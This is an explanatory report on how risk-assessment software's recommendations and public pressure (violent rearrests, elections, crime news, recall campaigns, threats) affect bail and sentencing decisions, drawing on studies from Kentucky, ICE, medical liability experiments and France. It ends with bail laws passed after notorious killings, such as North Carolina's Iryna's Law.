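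Now suppose the software recommends leniency. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can put some of the blame on whoever wrote the recommendation, which in Kentucky was the state legislature. If this reduces the judge's penalty for a failure from 50 to 35, the judge will now be lenient up to a risk of about 29%. A defendant with a 25% risk, who would have had to post bail money before, is now released without paying, although neither the forecast nor the judge's opinion of him has changed.

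Albright suggests that advice to be strict has the opposite effect, because a judge who rejects it takes a greater personal risk than one who had no advice. If that raised the judge's penalty for a failure to 70, the judge would be lenient only when the risk of failure was below about 14%. Kentucky made no strict recommendations, so its data can't test this.

The evidence that following the software protects a judge from blame is anecdotal. A school therapist told a reporter that it would be hard to let a student go after software had rated the student high-risk. Albright also attributes some of the anger at John Chisholm, the Milwaukee district attorney, to a bail amount that did not fit Darrell Brooks's risk assessment. If so, his office took blame for departing from an assessment that its prosecutor had not seen.

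Albright argues that lenient recommendations protect judges from blame, and cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky judges had a weaker excuse, because they could override the recommendation with a few words.

### Separating the recommendation from the forecast

Courts often introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky was unusual because judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the 2011 law added a lenient recommendation for low and moderate scores, and the scoring formula did not change.

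Albright could therefore test two explanations. If recommendations affect judges only by informing them about risk, adding them should not have changed judges' decisions. If they also reduce the blame judges face when a release turns out badly, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-scoring defendants.

Judges did become more lenient. The data covered about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. For defendants with low and moderate scores, the rate of release without money bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high scores. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

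A second comparison used borderline cases. Defendants with a risk score of 13 got the lenient recommendation and those with 14 got none, although their forecasts were almost the same. After the law, the rate of release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points higher for defendants who scored 13. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard the word "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because more of the defendants who scored 14 had felony convictions. That leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, or about 40% of the 16% release rate among defendants who scored 14.

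Even that figure may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have heard before. To estimate how often judges were already using it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference across that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives a lower bound of 4.6 points for the effect of the recommendation. This is why the estimate for borderline cases is a range of 30% to 40%.

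A simpler test is more persuasive. It uses the roughly 7% of cases that involved a misdemeanour charge and a defendant with no risk factors (no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending case). A judge doesn't need software to see that such a person is low-risk. Yet the rate of release without money bail in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, so the recommendation must have influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about risk.

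Albright's evidence does not show that following the software protected judges from blame. Albright observed bail orders, not criticism of judges or what judges feared, and infers the fear of blame from the change in their behaviour. Other motives would produce the same change. Some judges may have thought they should do what the legislature asked. Others may have found it easier to accept a default than to give an officer a reason for rejecting it.

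These other motives explain the plainly low-risk cases at least as well. In the invented example, the judge was already lenient below a 20% risk, so a recommendation would not change the decision for someone with a clean record. The model can explain the increase only if some judges saw almost no downside to needless strictness and so required money bail even when the risk was tiny. Some judges may well have thought that way, but obedience to a new law explains the increase without that assumption.

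The blame explanation also fits poorly with what happened later. Stevenson found that much of the initial rise in lenient bail under the Kentucky law had disappeared by 2016. A judge criticized for a release that year could still have blamed the legislature. If judges had become more lenient mainly because the law protected them from blame, the rise should have lasted longer, unless they had learned that the law offered little protection.

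### When immigration software stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use software that assesses flight risk and danger when they decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases continue. The software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until June 5, 2017, when ICE stopped it from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made just before and just after that date, and found that the share ending in release fell from around 10% to around 5%.

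Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges have been so unwilling to release people against a recommendation to detain. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, for instance, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, though they usually set money bail instead.

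We would expect this if lenient overrides are risky for the person who makes them. But an ICE officer has more to fear from a supervisor than from the press. After the change, officers ordered release against the software's advice slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman thinks the officers' lack of independence may explain why they followed detention advice so closely. He sees the episode mainly as an unannounced policy change that ICE made through its software. An officer who understands that management wants more detention will order more of it, whether or not he worries about being blamed if someone he releases commits a crime.

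The size of the effect is also uncertain because ICE changed how the software scored flight risk at the same time as it removed the recommendation, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. The software also began referring cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Kentucky's evidence is easier to interpret because its formula stayed the same.

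### What the public says about the judge

The more direct approach is to describe a bad outcome to people and ask whom they blame. Researchers did this in 2021 with two representative samples of American adults, about 2,800 people in total. Everyone read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian.

The story came in seven versions. In one, the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge had advice from software, from a probation officer or from both, and either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to send the man to prison. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they blamed the judge.

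| What the judge did | Blame compared with deciding alone |
|---|---|
| Followed the software's advice to grant probation | Higher by about 9% of the scale |
| Rejected the software's advice to imprison | Higher by about 6% of the scale |

People blamed judges who had the software slightly more than judges who didn't, whether the judges followed its advice or overrode it. The difference in blame between following and overriding was small enough to be chance. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. When the software had given bad advice, people put some blame on it but did not blame the judge any less. The advice also made no difference to whether they would vote for the judge.

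The researchers repeated the test in 2022 with 1,423 people and three versions of the story, in which the judge received no advice, followed the software's advice or rejected it. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and this time none was statistically significant. The software probably had little effect on average blame in either direction, which counts against the view that it protects judges much from public blame.

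The second experiment also suggested why following the software's advice doesn't protect a judge from blame. People who read that the judge had followed the software were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement, and people who thought so blamed the judge more. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on blame itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the stories people read but not the opinions they formed.

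When the judge rejected the software's advice, readers who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted them least. Many readers who distrusted experts seem to have thought rejecting the advice was reasonable. An override could therefore bring a judge more blame in one county than in another, depending on how much voters there trust experts.

These experiments concerned sentencing rather than bail, and the stories with and without advice also differed in other wording. They measured the reaction of ordinary readers with nothing at stake. A judge may worry more about a rival candidate, a police union or the victim's family, any of whom could campaign against the judge for rejecting the software's warning.

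The evidence from real cases is mixed. A newspaper expressed some sympathy for Xander Orenstein because Orenstein had followed the recommendation, but politicians still demanded Orenstein's resignation. Critics faulted Judge Reardon for relying on the software.

#### Blaming the adviser

In another bail experiment, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked 200 Americans about the adviser instead of the judge. Each person read eight real cases from Broward County, Florida, with recommendations based on COMPAS scores. The advice came from an AI program in four cases and from a human judge hired as an adviser in the other four.

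Participants blamed the program and the human adviser about equally, but not very much. They were more willing to say that the human adviser had the skills and authority for the task. They also assigned more blame for advice to grant bail than for advice to deny it, which fits the imbalance in blame that makes strictness safer for judges.

The judge followed the advice in every case, so the experiment can't show whether an override attracts extra blame. It also didn't test whether blaming the adviser made people more lenient toward the judge. The 2021 experiment suggests that it doesn't. The participants were also younger and much more liberal than the American public, so they aren't typical of the voters a judge has to worry about.

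People can also consider someone less responsible without punishing them less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), an experiment unrelated to courts, participants judged people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice to do so. They shifted slightly more of the responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, but did not punish the person who took the human's advice any less. If voters are similar, a judge could persuade them that the software shares the responsibility and still lose their votes.

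### Mock jurors and doctors

The evidence that going against software is risky is stronger in medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in a malpractice case. In one scenario, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some participants read that the radiologist worked without AI, some that an AI system had also missed the bleed, and some that the AI had detected it.

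| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In this experiment, contradicting the AI was considerably worse for the radiologist than having no AI, while agreeing with it helped only a little. If judges faced the same reaction, adopting risk software would expose them to more blame for lenient overrides without protecting them much when they followed its advice.

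When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people tend to think AI gets everything right unless they are told about its errors. He told Brown University that people have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts the AI once they know it isn't perfect.

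#### The same treatment, with and without the software's support

Two further experiments varied the doctor's treatment and the advice independently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) analysed answers from 1,356 American adults about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

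*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. The table rearranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received. A higher rating means participants found the decision more reasonable.

| Experiment and dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor went against the AI |
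|---|---|---|
| Tobia and colleagues, standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Tobia and colleagues, larger dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, larger dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Each row compares doctors who gave the same dose and caused the same harm. Going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points at either dose in the first experiment and by 0.42 points in the second. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly emphasise that the overall pattern was the same, but the drop was only about a third as large. Public attitudes to AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023, or the first result may have been unusually large. Bernstein told Penn State that perceptions of AI and their effect on liability are "evolving quickly".

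Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the American public overall. But like the public, they thought that when the AI recommended standard care, rejecting its advice was less reasonable than accepting it.

Both dosage experiments show that following AI advice looks better than rejecting it. Neither included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether having AI leaves a doctor better or worse off. Tobia and colleagues state this limit.

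#### Would the public judge a judge in the same way?

The medical results may not carry over to bail, and the only court experiments that made the same comparison found much smaller differences. A likely reason is that the radiologist missed a bleed that was on the scan and that the AI detected. A risk score is only a forecast, so a judge who releases a high-scoring defendant has not overlooked a fact in the same way. People may also see deciding on release as the judge's own job more than they see reading a scan as the radiologist's.

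Doctors may be able to reduce their risk of being found liable by showing that they did their own work. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. Judges who followed software were similarly criticised for not using their own judgement. Giving specific reasons for a release might therefore help protect a judge from blame, whether or not the software agreed.

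Information about the software's errors might also help protect a judge from blame. In Harris County, about nine in ten released defendants with the PSA's violence flag had no new violent arrest. Someone who knows that may be less inclined to think that a judge who released a flagged defendant ignored an obvious danger. The effect on mock jurors makes this plausible, but those jurors learned the error rate as part of the evidence, and a voter who hears about a killing on the news may never learn it.

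## How do judges behave after a released defendant commits a serious crime?

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges became stricter after hearing a case about a violent crime by someone on pretrial release. They jailed more people unconnected to that crime, and their decisions returned to normal within four shifts. Other researchers have found that judges made harsher decisions before elections, after television news about crime, and during a campaign to remove a judge. There is much less evidence that the harsher decisions prevented crime.

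Most of this research examines how other judges react, rather than the judge who ordered the release. The evidence on that judge is only anecdotal, and it is mixed. Ronald Kessler later released another man on the same charge, while Xander Orenstein was removed from arraignments and had no chance to handle later ones differently.

### After a violent rearrest

Angelova and colleagues examined how bail judges behave after hearing the case of someone arrested, while on pretrial release, for homicide or another violent first-degree felony, such as rape or kidnapping. A different judge had usually ordered the earlier release, so the judge hearing the new case usually has no mistake of her own to regret. She also learns almost nothing from it about the next defendant, who has no connection with the crime. The study did not consider whether newspapers or television had covered these crimes, so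 its results don't measure a response to publicity.

The researchers followed 60 judges. Of these, 51 heard at least one such case, and the other nine served as a comparison. The researchers compared each of the 51 judges' release rates in the shifts just before the first such case with the rate in the four shifts after it. They adjusted for the defendants' records, the kind of shift and each judge's usual strictness. Release rates were not already falling before the first such case, and the mix of cases did not change after it.

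Release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the four shifts. The drop was largest in the second shift, and by the fourth the judges had returned to their usual rate. The table shows the change for separate groups of judges and defendants, with 95% margins of error calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Group | Change in release rate (points) | Margin of error (points) |
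|---|---|---|
| All cases | −5.4 | ±3.3 |
| Judges who predict misconduct poorly | −5.6 | ±4.3 |
| Better judges | +0.2 | ±4.3 |
| Non-white defendants | −10.0 | ±4.5 |
| White defendants | −0.7 | ±4.7 |
| Defendants on probation or parole | −9.4 | ±7.4 |
| Other defendants | −3.6 | ±2.4 |

The clearest difference in the table is by race. Non-white defendants became 10 percentage points less likely to be released, with no detectable change for white defendants. Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges were matching people to a stereotype. Non-white defendants make up a larger share of those arrested for serious violence while on release, so a judge with such a case fresh in mind may see the next non-white defendant as similar, regardless of that person's own record.

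The difference between the two groups of judges is less certain. The reaction appeared only among the judges who, by the study's estimates, very probably did worse than the software. But the gap between the groups is 5.8 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so chance could just about explain it. In the abstract of the journal version, Angelova and colleagues still describe the better judges as less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

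Most of the additional detentions were harsh overrides, in which the judge detained a defendant whom the software recommended releasing. Judges in this city normally detained 12% of such defendants. For a few shifts, that rate rose by 5.2 percentage points, to about 17%.

#### Did the extra strictness prevent anything?

The misconduct rate among released defendants fell by 0.1 points, which is not a detectable change. If judges had started to pick out the more dangerous defendants, the people they still released should have behaved better than before. Angelova and colleagues therefore take this as a sign that judges were overreacting and had not learned anything useful about risk.

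The result is a rate among released people, not a count of crimes. At the city's normal rates, judges would release about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and 132 of those released would miss court or be arrested again. The result implies that after a violent case they would release about 776, of whom about 123 would miss court or be arrested again. Jailing 54 more people would therefore prevent misconduct by about nine of them, while the other 45 would be jailed even though they would have come to court and not been arrested again.

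The 0.1-point estimate is rough, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points in either direction. If half of the 54 would have offended or missed court, the misconduct rate would have dropped by only about 2.4 points, which a study of this size could easily have missed. So the misconduct figures alone can't establish that the judges chose badly. The better evidence of overreaction is that the judges became harsher mainly toward people with low scores, treated defendants differently by race, and stopped acting on the supposed danger after a few shifts.

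#### Memory or fear of blame

Angelova and colleagues attribute the pattern to the "availability" heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. Angelova and colleagues compare the judges with doctors in a study by Singh (2021). After complications in a vaginal or caesarean birth, the doctors were more likely to switch to the other method for their next patient, and patients did worse as a result.

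Memory fits the data better than fear of blame does, although the study did not ask judges what they were thinking. Seeing a colleague's release go wrong might make a judge worry about her own reputation. But if that were her main concern, she would have most reason to avoid lenient overrides, and the reaction was concentrated among defendants with a recommendation to release. The fear would probably also have lasted longer than a few shifts.

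### Before an election

Judges facing re-election have a more personal reason to worry about releasing a defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who were up for re-election with colleagues who were not. The elections were partisan and competitive, so opponents had a motive to look for a bad decision.

Angelova and colleagues used data on 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. In the appendix, they count 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 and 38 who did not. Over the whole period, the two groups had similar caseloads and made similar decisions. The software recommended detention for 20% of the defendants each group saw, and both groups released about two-thirds of those defendants anyway. The researchers measured how the difference between the groups changed in each quarter before and after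 the vote.

Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow the software's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Shortly afterward, their release decisions returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind will not lead judges to use software more effectively.

Judges overrode the software less often in this episode, which a court that tracked only override rates might have misread as growing confidence in the software. In the earlier study, judges overrode it more often after a violent rearrest. Judges had become stricter in both cases, and the override rate rose or fell depending on whether the software had recommended releasing or detaining the defendants they newly detained.

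*Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004), an older study of sentencing, offers a reason why elections would make judges harsher. It assumes that voters know very little about what trial judges do, so a single publicised case can decide what they think of a judge. Voters are also more likely to notice a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy. A judge who wants to keep her job therefore has a reason to be harsh in every case, since she can't know in advance which one will become famous. At the time, trial judges in 39 American states had to stand for re-election periodically.

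The same reasoning applies to bail with more force, because needless detention is even harder for voters to notice than an excessive sentence.

The finding on misconduct again needs some care, because this time the researchers counted misconduct among all defendants, including those in jail, who could neither miss court nor commit a new crime in the city. Detaining more people should therefore lower the rate almost automatically. If judges jailed an additional 10 out of every 100 high-risk defendants, they would prevent about three cases of misconduct, based on the 29% rate among similar released defendants in the mid-Atlantic study. High-risk defendants are only a fifth of the total, so the rate among all defendants would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. With 17 judges on the ballot, the study could easily have missed a change of that size.

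### Television news about crime

Neither of those studies measured the effect of news coverage. The best evidence on that comes from France. *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection* (Philippe and Ouss, 2017) examined 16,342 criminal cases that ended in a jury trial between 2004 and 2010. The cases involved the most serious crimes, mainly murder, rape and armed robbery. In each trial, nine members of the public and three professional judges decided both the verdict and the sentence.

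French courts set the dates of these trials months in advance, so the amount of crime news on television the evening before a verdict is a matter of chance. Philippe and Ouss collected the contents of the two main 8 p.m. broadcasts, which together had about 13 million viewers. They left out stories about trials and new laws so that the news was not about the case in court. They then compared similar defendants whose verdicts came after more or less crime news.

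Sentences were 26 days longer on average for each additional crime story on the evening before the verdict. Defendants whose verdicts followed any crime coverage got about 86 days more than those whose verdicts followed none, an increase of 2.4% on an average sentence of around ten years. French juries nearly always choose a whole number of years, so in practice about one in four of the defendants whose verdicts followed crime coverage got an extra year and the rest got no extra time.

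The figure of 86 days is the more informative of the two. When Philippe and Ouss considered the presence of crime news and the number of stories together, only the presence of crime news had an effect. Stories from two evenings before the verdict had no effect, even when the trial was already under way. News about strikes, unemployment or natural disasters had no effect either, so the result cannot be explained simply by bad news putting jurors in a bad mood.

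Crime news did not make juries more likely to convict. Sentences were about 40 days shorter when the news covered miscarriages of justice, but most of that coverage was about one case in which a court had wrongly convicted a group of people of child abuse.

#### Professional judges and prosecutors

Professional judges sitting without a jury showed no reaction to crime news, which is the most relevant result for bail. Philippe and Ouss found no effect on sentences for serious misdemeanours, which French judges decide alone. Among teenagers tried for serious crimes, those who were under 16 at the time of the crime face judges without a jury, while older ones face a court that includes members of the public. Crime news lengthened sentences only for the older group, but whether the difference between the groups is statistically significant depends on how the researchers measured coverage.

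French judges differ from American bail judges in ways that could affect how they respond to crime news. They pass competitive exams, hold secure appointments and never face voters. They also hear evidence at length, which the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not. The French result is good evidence that the previous night's television news doesn't strongly influence professionally trained judges. It doesn't rule out a reaction among elected judges who make rapid decisions, especially when the news is about a defendant released by a colleague.

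Publicity can also change a case before it reaches a judge. *Breaking News* (Stricot, 2025) examines 792,802 French cases of sexual or partner violence between 2012 and 2019. Each additional television story about a crime against a woman raised the prosecution rate for other such cases over the following week by 0.54 percentage points, from a base of 23%. That is an increase of 2.3%, or about 260 more prosecutions a year. The stories had no effect on judges' verdicts or sentences.

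Stricot also found that the additional prosecutions ended in conviction as often as the others, so prosecutors had not begun bringing weak cases. The news seems to have made them pursue good cases that they would otherwise have dropped. If American prosecutors react similarly, a judge who never watches the news might still receive more requests for detention in the week after a notorious crime.

### The campaign to recall Judge Persky

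In some states, voters can remove a judge mid-term through a recall election. On June 2, 2016, Judge Aaron Persky of Santa Clara County, California, sentenced Brock Turner, a Stanford student athlete, to six months in jail for sexually assaulting Chanel Miller. Turner could have received 14 years. Four days later, a Stanford law professor announced a campaign to recall Persky. The campaign raised more than a million dollars, and voters removed him in June 2018.

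In *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections*, Gordon and Yntiso (2022) studied how the recall campaign affected other judges' sentencing. They compared sentences imposed just before the campaign was announced with those imposed just after. The abstract of an earlier version, *A Silent Corrupting Force?*, gives the sample as more than 22,000 sentences from six California counties. Cases arrive in court steadily, so gradual changes in crime or the law would not easily explain a sudden jump on that date.

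Gordon and Yntiso mainly measured sentences as a share of the legal maximum. That share jumped by about 30% when the recall campaign was announced, according to their JOP Blog post, *Collateral Damage from a Targeted Recall Campaign*. A hypothetical judge who had been giving 20% of the maximum would now give 26%, which adds about seven months for a defendant facing up to ten years.

Turner's sentence, the outcry over it, the announcement and a primary election all fell within about a week. Any of them could have frightened judges, which makes the study harder to interpret. Gordon and Yntiso tested the other explanations, including that prosecutors had exploited the public mood, and concluded they were unlikely. Which explanation is right matters little here, because all of these events were part of the same wave of public anger.

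Sentences did not jump again when voters removed Persky two years later. Gordon and Yntiso think judges already expected him to lose and had adjusted. The announcement of the recall campaign also received far more news coverage than the result, so a widely discussed threat of recall may influence judges more than the vote itself.

The increase was greatest for nonsexual violent crimes and smallest for sex crimes, the kind that had caused the anger, although the data included few sex crimes. Someone convicted of an ordinary assault could therefore get a longer sentence because of public outrage about a different crime and a different judge.

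A retired judge from Persky's county who had opposed the recall argued in The Emancipator (2023), an American magazine about race, that the burden of harsher sentencing fell disproportionately on Black and brown people. In Gordon and Yntiso's data, the largest increase was for white defendants, and existing racial disparities did not change. The burden could still have fallen disproportionately on Black and Hispanic people because they are overrepresented among Californian defendants, so even a uniform increase adds a disproportionate amount of prison time to their communities. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, the change in how defendants were treated depended on their race.

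Persky was sentencing a defendant who had already been convicted. A bail judge might react less to a recall campaign, because releasing someone who is presumed innocent is easier to defend. Or she might react more, because a released defendant can commit a new crime while voters are still deciding.

### Threats and harassment

Judges also face threats to their safety. In Chicago, Judge Thomas Nowinski stopped hearing domestic violence cases after anonymous threats. He had released Constantin Beldie with a GPS monitor before the death of Beldie's wife. Buckley reported in *Judge who made controversial electronic monitoring decision not hearing domestic violence cases* that advocates against domestic violence had called for his reassignment. Nowinski had also drawn criticism for refusing an emergency protective order in another case that ended in the killing of an 11-year-old boy.

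Some judges receive threats even when the released defendant has committed no new crime. In October 2025 a judge in Winnebago County, Illinois, refused to detain Varianna Parsons, a 20-year-old charged with murder and obstruction of justice. Evidence at the hearing showed that Parsons was not the person alleged to have carried out the killing. Two days later the county's chief prosecutor wrote on Facebook that he would challenge the decision, and the mayor of Rockford called it "unacceptable", according to *Not Guilty after 170 Days in Jail Awaiting Trial* by the Coalition to End Money Bond, which campaigns against pretrial detention.

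The county's chief judge, John S. Lowry, responded with a public statement, dated October 15 on the 17th Judicial Circuit's *Press Releases* page. In *Official Statement from Chief Judge John S. Lowry*, he wrote that threats against the judge had escalated after a public official's remarks to the media, endangering her and her family. The official had not been in court. Lowry said that people who disagree with a ruling should appeal it or ask the court to reconsider.

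The prosecutor did ask, and a second judge reversed the decision and sent Parsons to jail. Parsons spent 170 days there before being acquitted. The Coalition to End Money Bond wonders whether the second judge was thinking about the attacks on her colleague. She may have been, but the coalition offers no direct evidence, and a judge who hears new arguments may reach a different conclusion for legal reasons. The acquittal does not settle the matter either, because a bail judge has to assess danger before the evidence is tested at trial. The first judge suffered personally for releasing someone, but nobody reported any threats against the second for jailing a defendant who was later acquitted.

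In July 2025, a judge in Lake County, Illinois, received threats over the release of a Waukegan man who faced several charges in connection with the death of a woman whose body police had found at his home. The law required his release because none of the charges was on the list for which Illinois allows detention, and prosecutors had not asked for it. According to the court's statement in Shaw Local's *19th Judicial Circuit issues statement after threats against judge* (2025), the threats seemed to come from an inaccurate news release by a federal law enforcement agency and mistaken reports and social media posts.

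Politicians continue to single out individual judges. In August 2026 a Cook County judge rejected prosecutors' request to detain a driver after a fatal crash and put the driver on electronic monitoring instead. Susana Mendoza, the state comptroller and a candidate for mayor of Chicago, criticised the judge for this, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *Mendoza Exploits Tragedy, Attacking a Cook County judge* (2026). Wisconsin's chief justice, Jill J. Karofsky, described a "massive increase" in attacks on judges in a statement issued the day after a court sentenced someone for threatening her (*Statement of Chief Justice Jill J. Karofsky*, 2026). She was writing about judges in general, not about bail.

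These accounts show that the threats happen, but not how often, or whether a judge who receives one goes on to jail more people. In Nowinski's case, the threats did a different kind of damage by taking a judge away from the cases in which he had experience.

Courts can also respond to a killing by changing their procedures. After Beldie's wife died, the Circuit Court of Cook County promised to require defendants who appear to have violated GPS conditions to come to court the next day. It estimated that proper monitoring would take 153 more staff and $23.9 million. The court revised its monitoring rules again after police arrested Lawrence Reed, who they say attacked a train passenger while on electronic monitoring. Its new chief judge had set up a committee on how officials report and act on violations, according to WTTW News' *Cook County’s Chief Judge Announces New Revisions to Electronic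 Monitoring Program*. Such changes address the monitoring failure in Beldie's case, which jailing more low-risk defendants would not have prevented.

### Is this proper accountability?

Many people think judges should respond to public anger. A judge who releases a defendant accepts some risk on behalf of everyone else, and voters have a reasonable claim to decide how much risk is acceptable because they live with the consequences. *California's Electorate Runs the Game in Recall Elections* concludes that concerns about the recall power itself are unwarranted, although the procedures need reform. In a guide for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, Sanford Gordon, who studied the Persky campaign, describes a trade-off in which elections make judges more accountable but less independent and impartial.

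Neither American bail study found a detectable fall in misconduct when judges were under pressure, although both were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. There is therefore little sign that pressure on judges reduces crime by released defendants, which may be what voters mainly want. A defender of judicial elections can fairly reply that even a small fall would be a benefit, and that judges in the election study at least directed their strictness at the defendants with the highest risk scores.

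But voters may want strictness for its own sake, or care more about one murder than about a hundred missed hearings. If so, the misconduct figures are irrelevant, and a judge who becomes stricter is doing what the public asked. Violent crimes by released defendants are also so rare that neither study could have reliably measured a change in them.

The timing of the judges' behaviour is a more serious problem for that argument. Judges on the ballot changed their decisions in the months before a vote and changed them back shortly after it, while their voters presumably wanted the same thing throughout. Two defendants with the same score and record could get different decisions because police arrested one of them just before an election. Judges might reasonably follow changes in public opinion about crime, but those changes happen more slowly. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021), which models sentencing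 by elected prosecutors and assumes that harshness wins votes, predicts that the difference between election years and other years should have shrunk as American attitudes softened after 1994.

Judges' reaction to a violent rearrest is even harder to defend as accountability to voters, who had not asked for anything and in many cases may not have known about the crime. Voters also could not lawfully instruct a judge to detain more non-white defendants without also detaining more white defendants.

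Public attention can improve decisions, as it seems to have done with French prosecutors, who had been dropping cases they had the evidence to win and needed a reason to pursue them. But public pressure gives a bail judge no new evidence about the defendant. Voters who want fewer releases can instead ask their legislature to change the rules, which would apply to every defendant, whether or not an election was near.

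## How have lawmakers changed judges' powers after such cases?

The laws that followed these killings mostly bypass the risk software. Legislators in North Carolina and Alabama tied release to the charge or the defendant's record rather than telling judges to follow the scores more closely. A North Carolina judge may now see a low risk score for someone the law presumes should stay in jail. Illinois and California have instead made it harder to detain defendants, and in California even a defendant with the highest risk score usually has a right to release.

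A legislature can narrow judges' discretion by forbidding release for certain charges, or by presuming detention unless the judge finds a reason to release. It can require written findings, which leaves every option open but lets critics find the judge's reasons if a released defendant reoffends. Lawmakers can also require judges to consider a risk score, as Kentucky did in 2011, or bar them from using one. Making judges easier to suspend or remove doesn't change the rules on release, but it puts judges at greater personal risk if they make a mistake.

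| Law or ruling | Main change | Effect on the software's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Iryna's Law, North Carolina, 2025 | Presumes detention for violent charges and limits the forms of release | Mostly bypasses it |
| Aniah's Law, Alabama, 2022 and 2026 | Lets judges deny bail for listed charges | Leaves it alone, but gives judges another way to act on a high score |
| Federal executive order, 2025 | Puts pressure on places that have ended money bail | Bypasses it |
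| Illinois law passed in 2021 | Abolishes money bail and presumes release | Keeps it as an optional aid |
| California ruling, 2026 | Requires affordable bail and restricts detention | Stops a high score from justifying detention by itself |

### North Carolina: Iryna's Law

The North Carolina Senate passed Iryna's Law on September 22, 2025, a month after Iryna Zarutska was killed on a Charlotte train. The House passed it the next day, 81 to 31, and Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, signed it on October 3, according to Carolina Journal's *Stein signs Iryna's Law into law*. Most of its pretrial release rules took effect on December 1. Bromell (2025) explains them in *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release*, written for the University of North Carolina's School of Government.

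The law creates a category of "violent offenses" that covers murder, the more serious felonies involving force or the threat of it, felonies that require sex offender registration, and a list of other crimes, including some that involve fentanyl. For anyone charged with one of these, the judge must presume against release. If the defence overcomes that presumption, the judge must require a secured bond, which takes money or property up front, and may add house arrest. The judge must impose house arrest, where it is available, if the defendant has an earlier conviction for a violent offense or was already on release for another violent charge.

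Other defendants face restrictions because of their record, whatever the new charge. Those with three or more convictions from separate court sessions in the past ten years, each for at least a Class 1 misdemeanour, cannot get an unsecured bond (a promise to pay if they miss court) or go free under another person's supervision. Possessing drug paraphernalia is a Class 1 misdemeanour, according to Crumpler (2026), who covers jails for North Carolina Health News. Someone convicted of it three times in a decade could therefore face money bail when charged with shoplifting. When judges release someone with such a record, or someone charged with a violent offence, they must explain the conditions in writing and show that they considered the defendant's criminal history.

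Everyone else can still get an unsecured bond. Iryna's Law did abolish release on a written promise to appear, which DeCarlos Brown was given in January 2025. Carolina Journal's *Criminal justice bill Iryna's Law heads to the governor* described this as eliminating "cashless bail", but that overstates the change, because an unsecured bond also requires no payment on the day of release.

Judges must now obtain and consider a report on the defendant's whole criminal history. Previously, convictions were the only part of that history they had to consider. Judges must also consider the defendant's housing, and arresting officers must tell them about behaviour that suggests danger. Bromell adds that the law changes how the state can discipline magistrates, the officials who make many of the first decisions on release.

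Brown might well have been released even under these rules. Misusing 911 is not a violent offence under the new definition, and his armed robbery conviction dated from 2014, more than ten years before his release. Unless he had three later convictions, a magistrate could still have released him on an unsecured bond.

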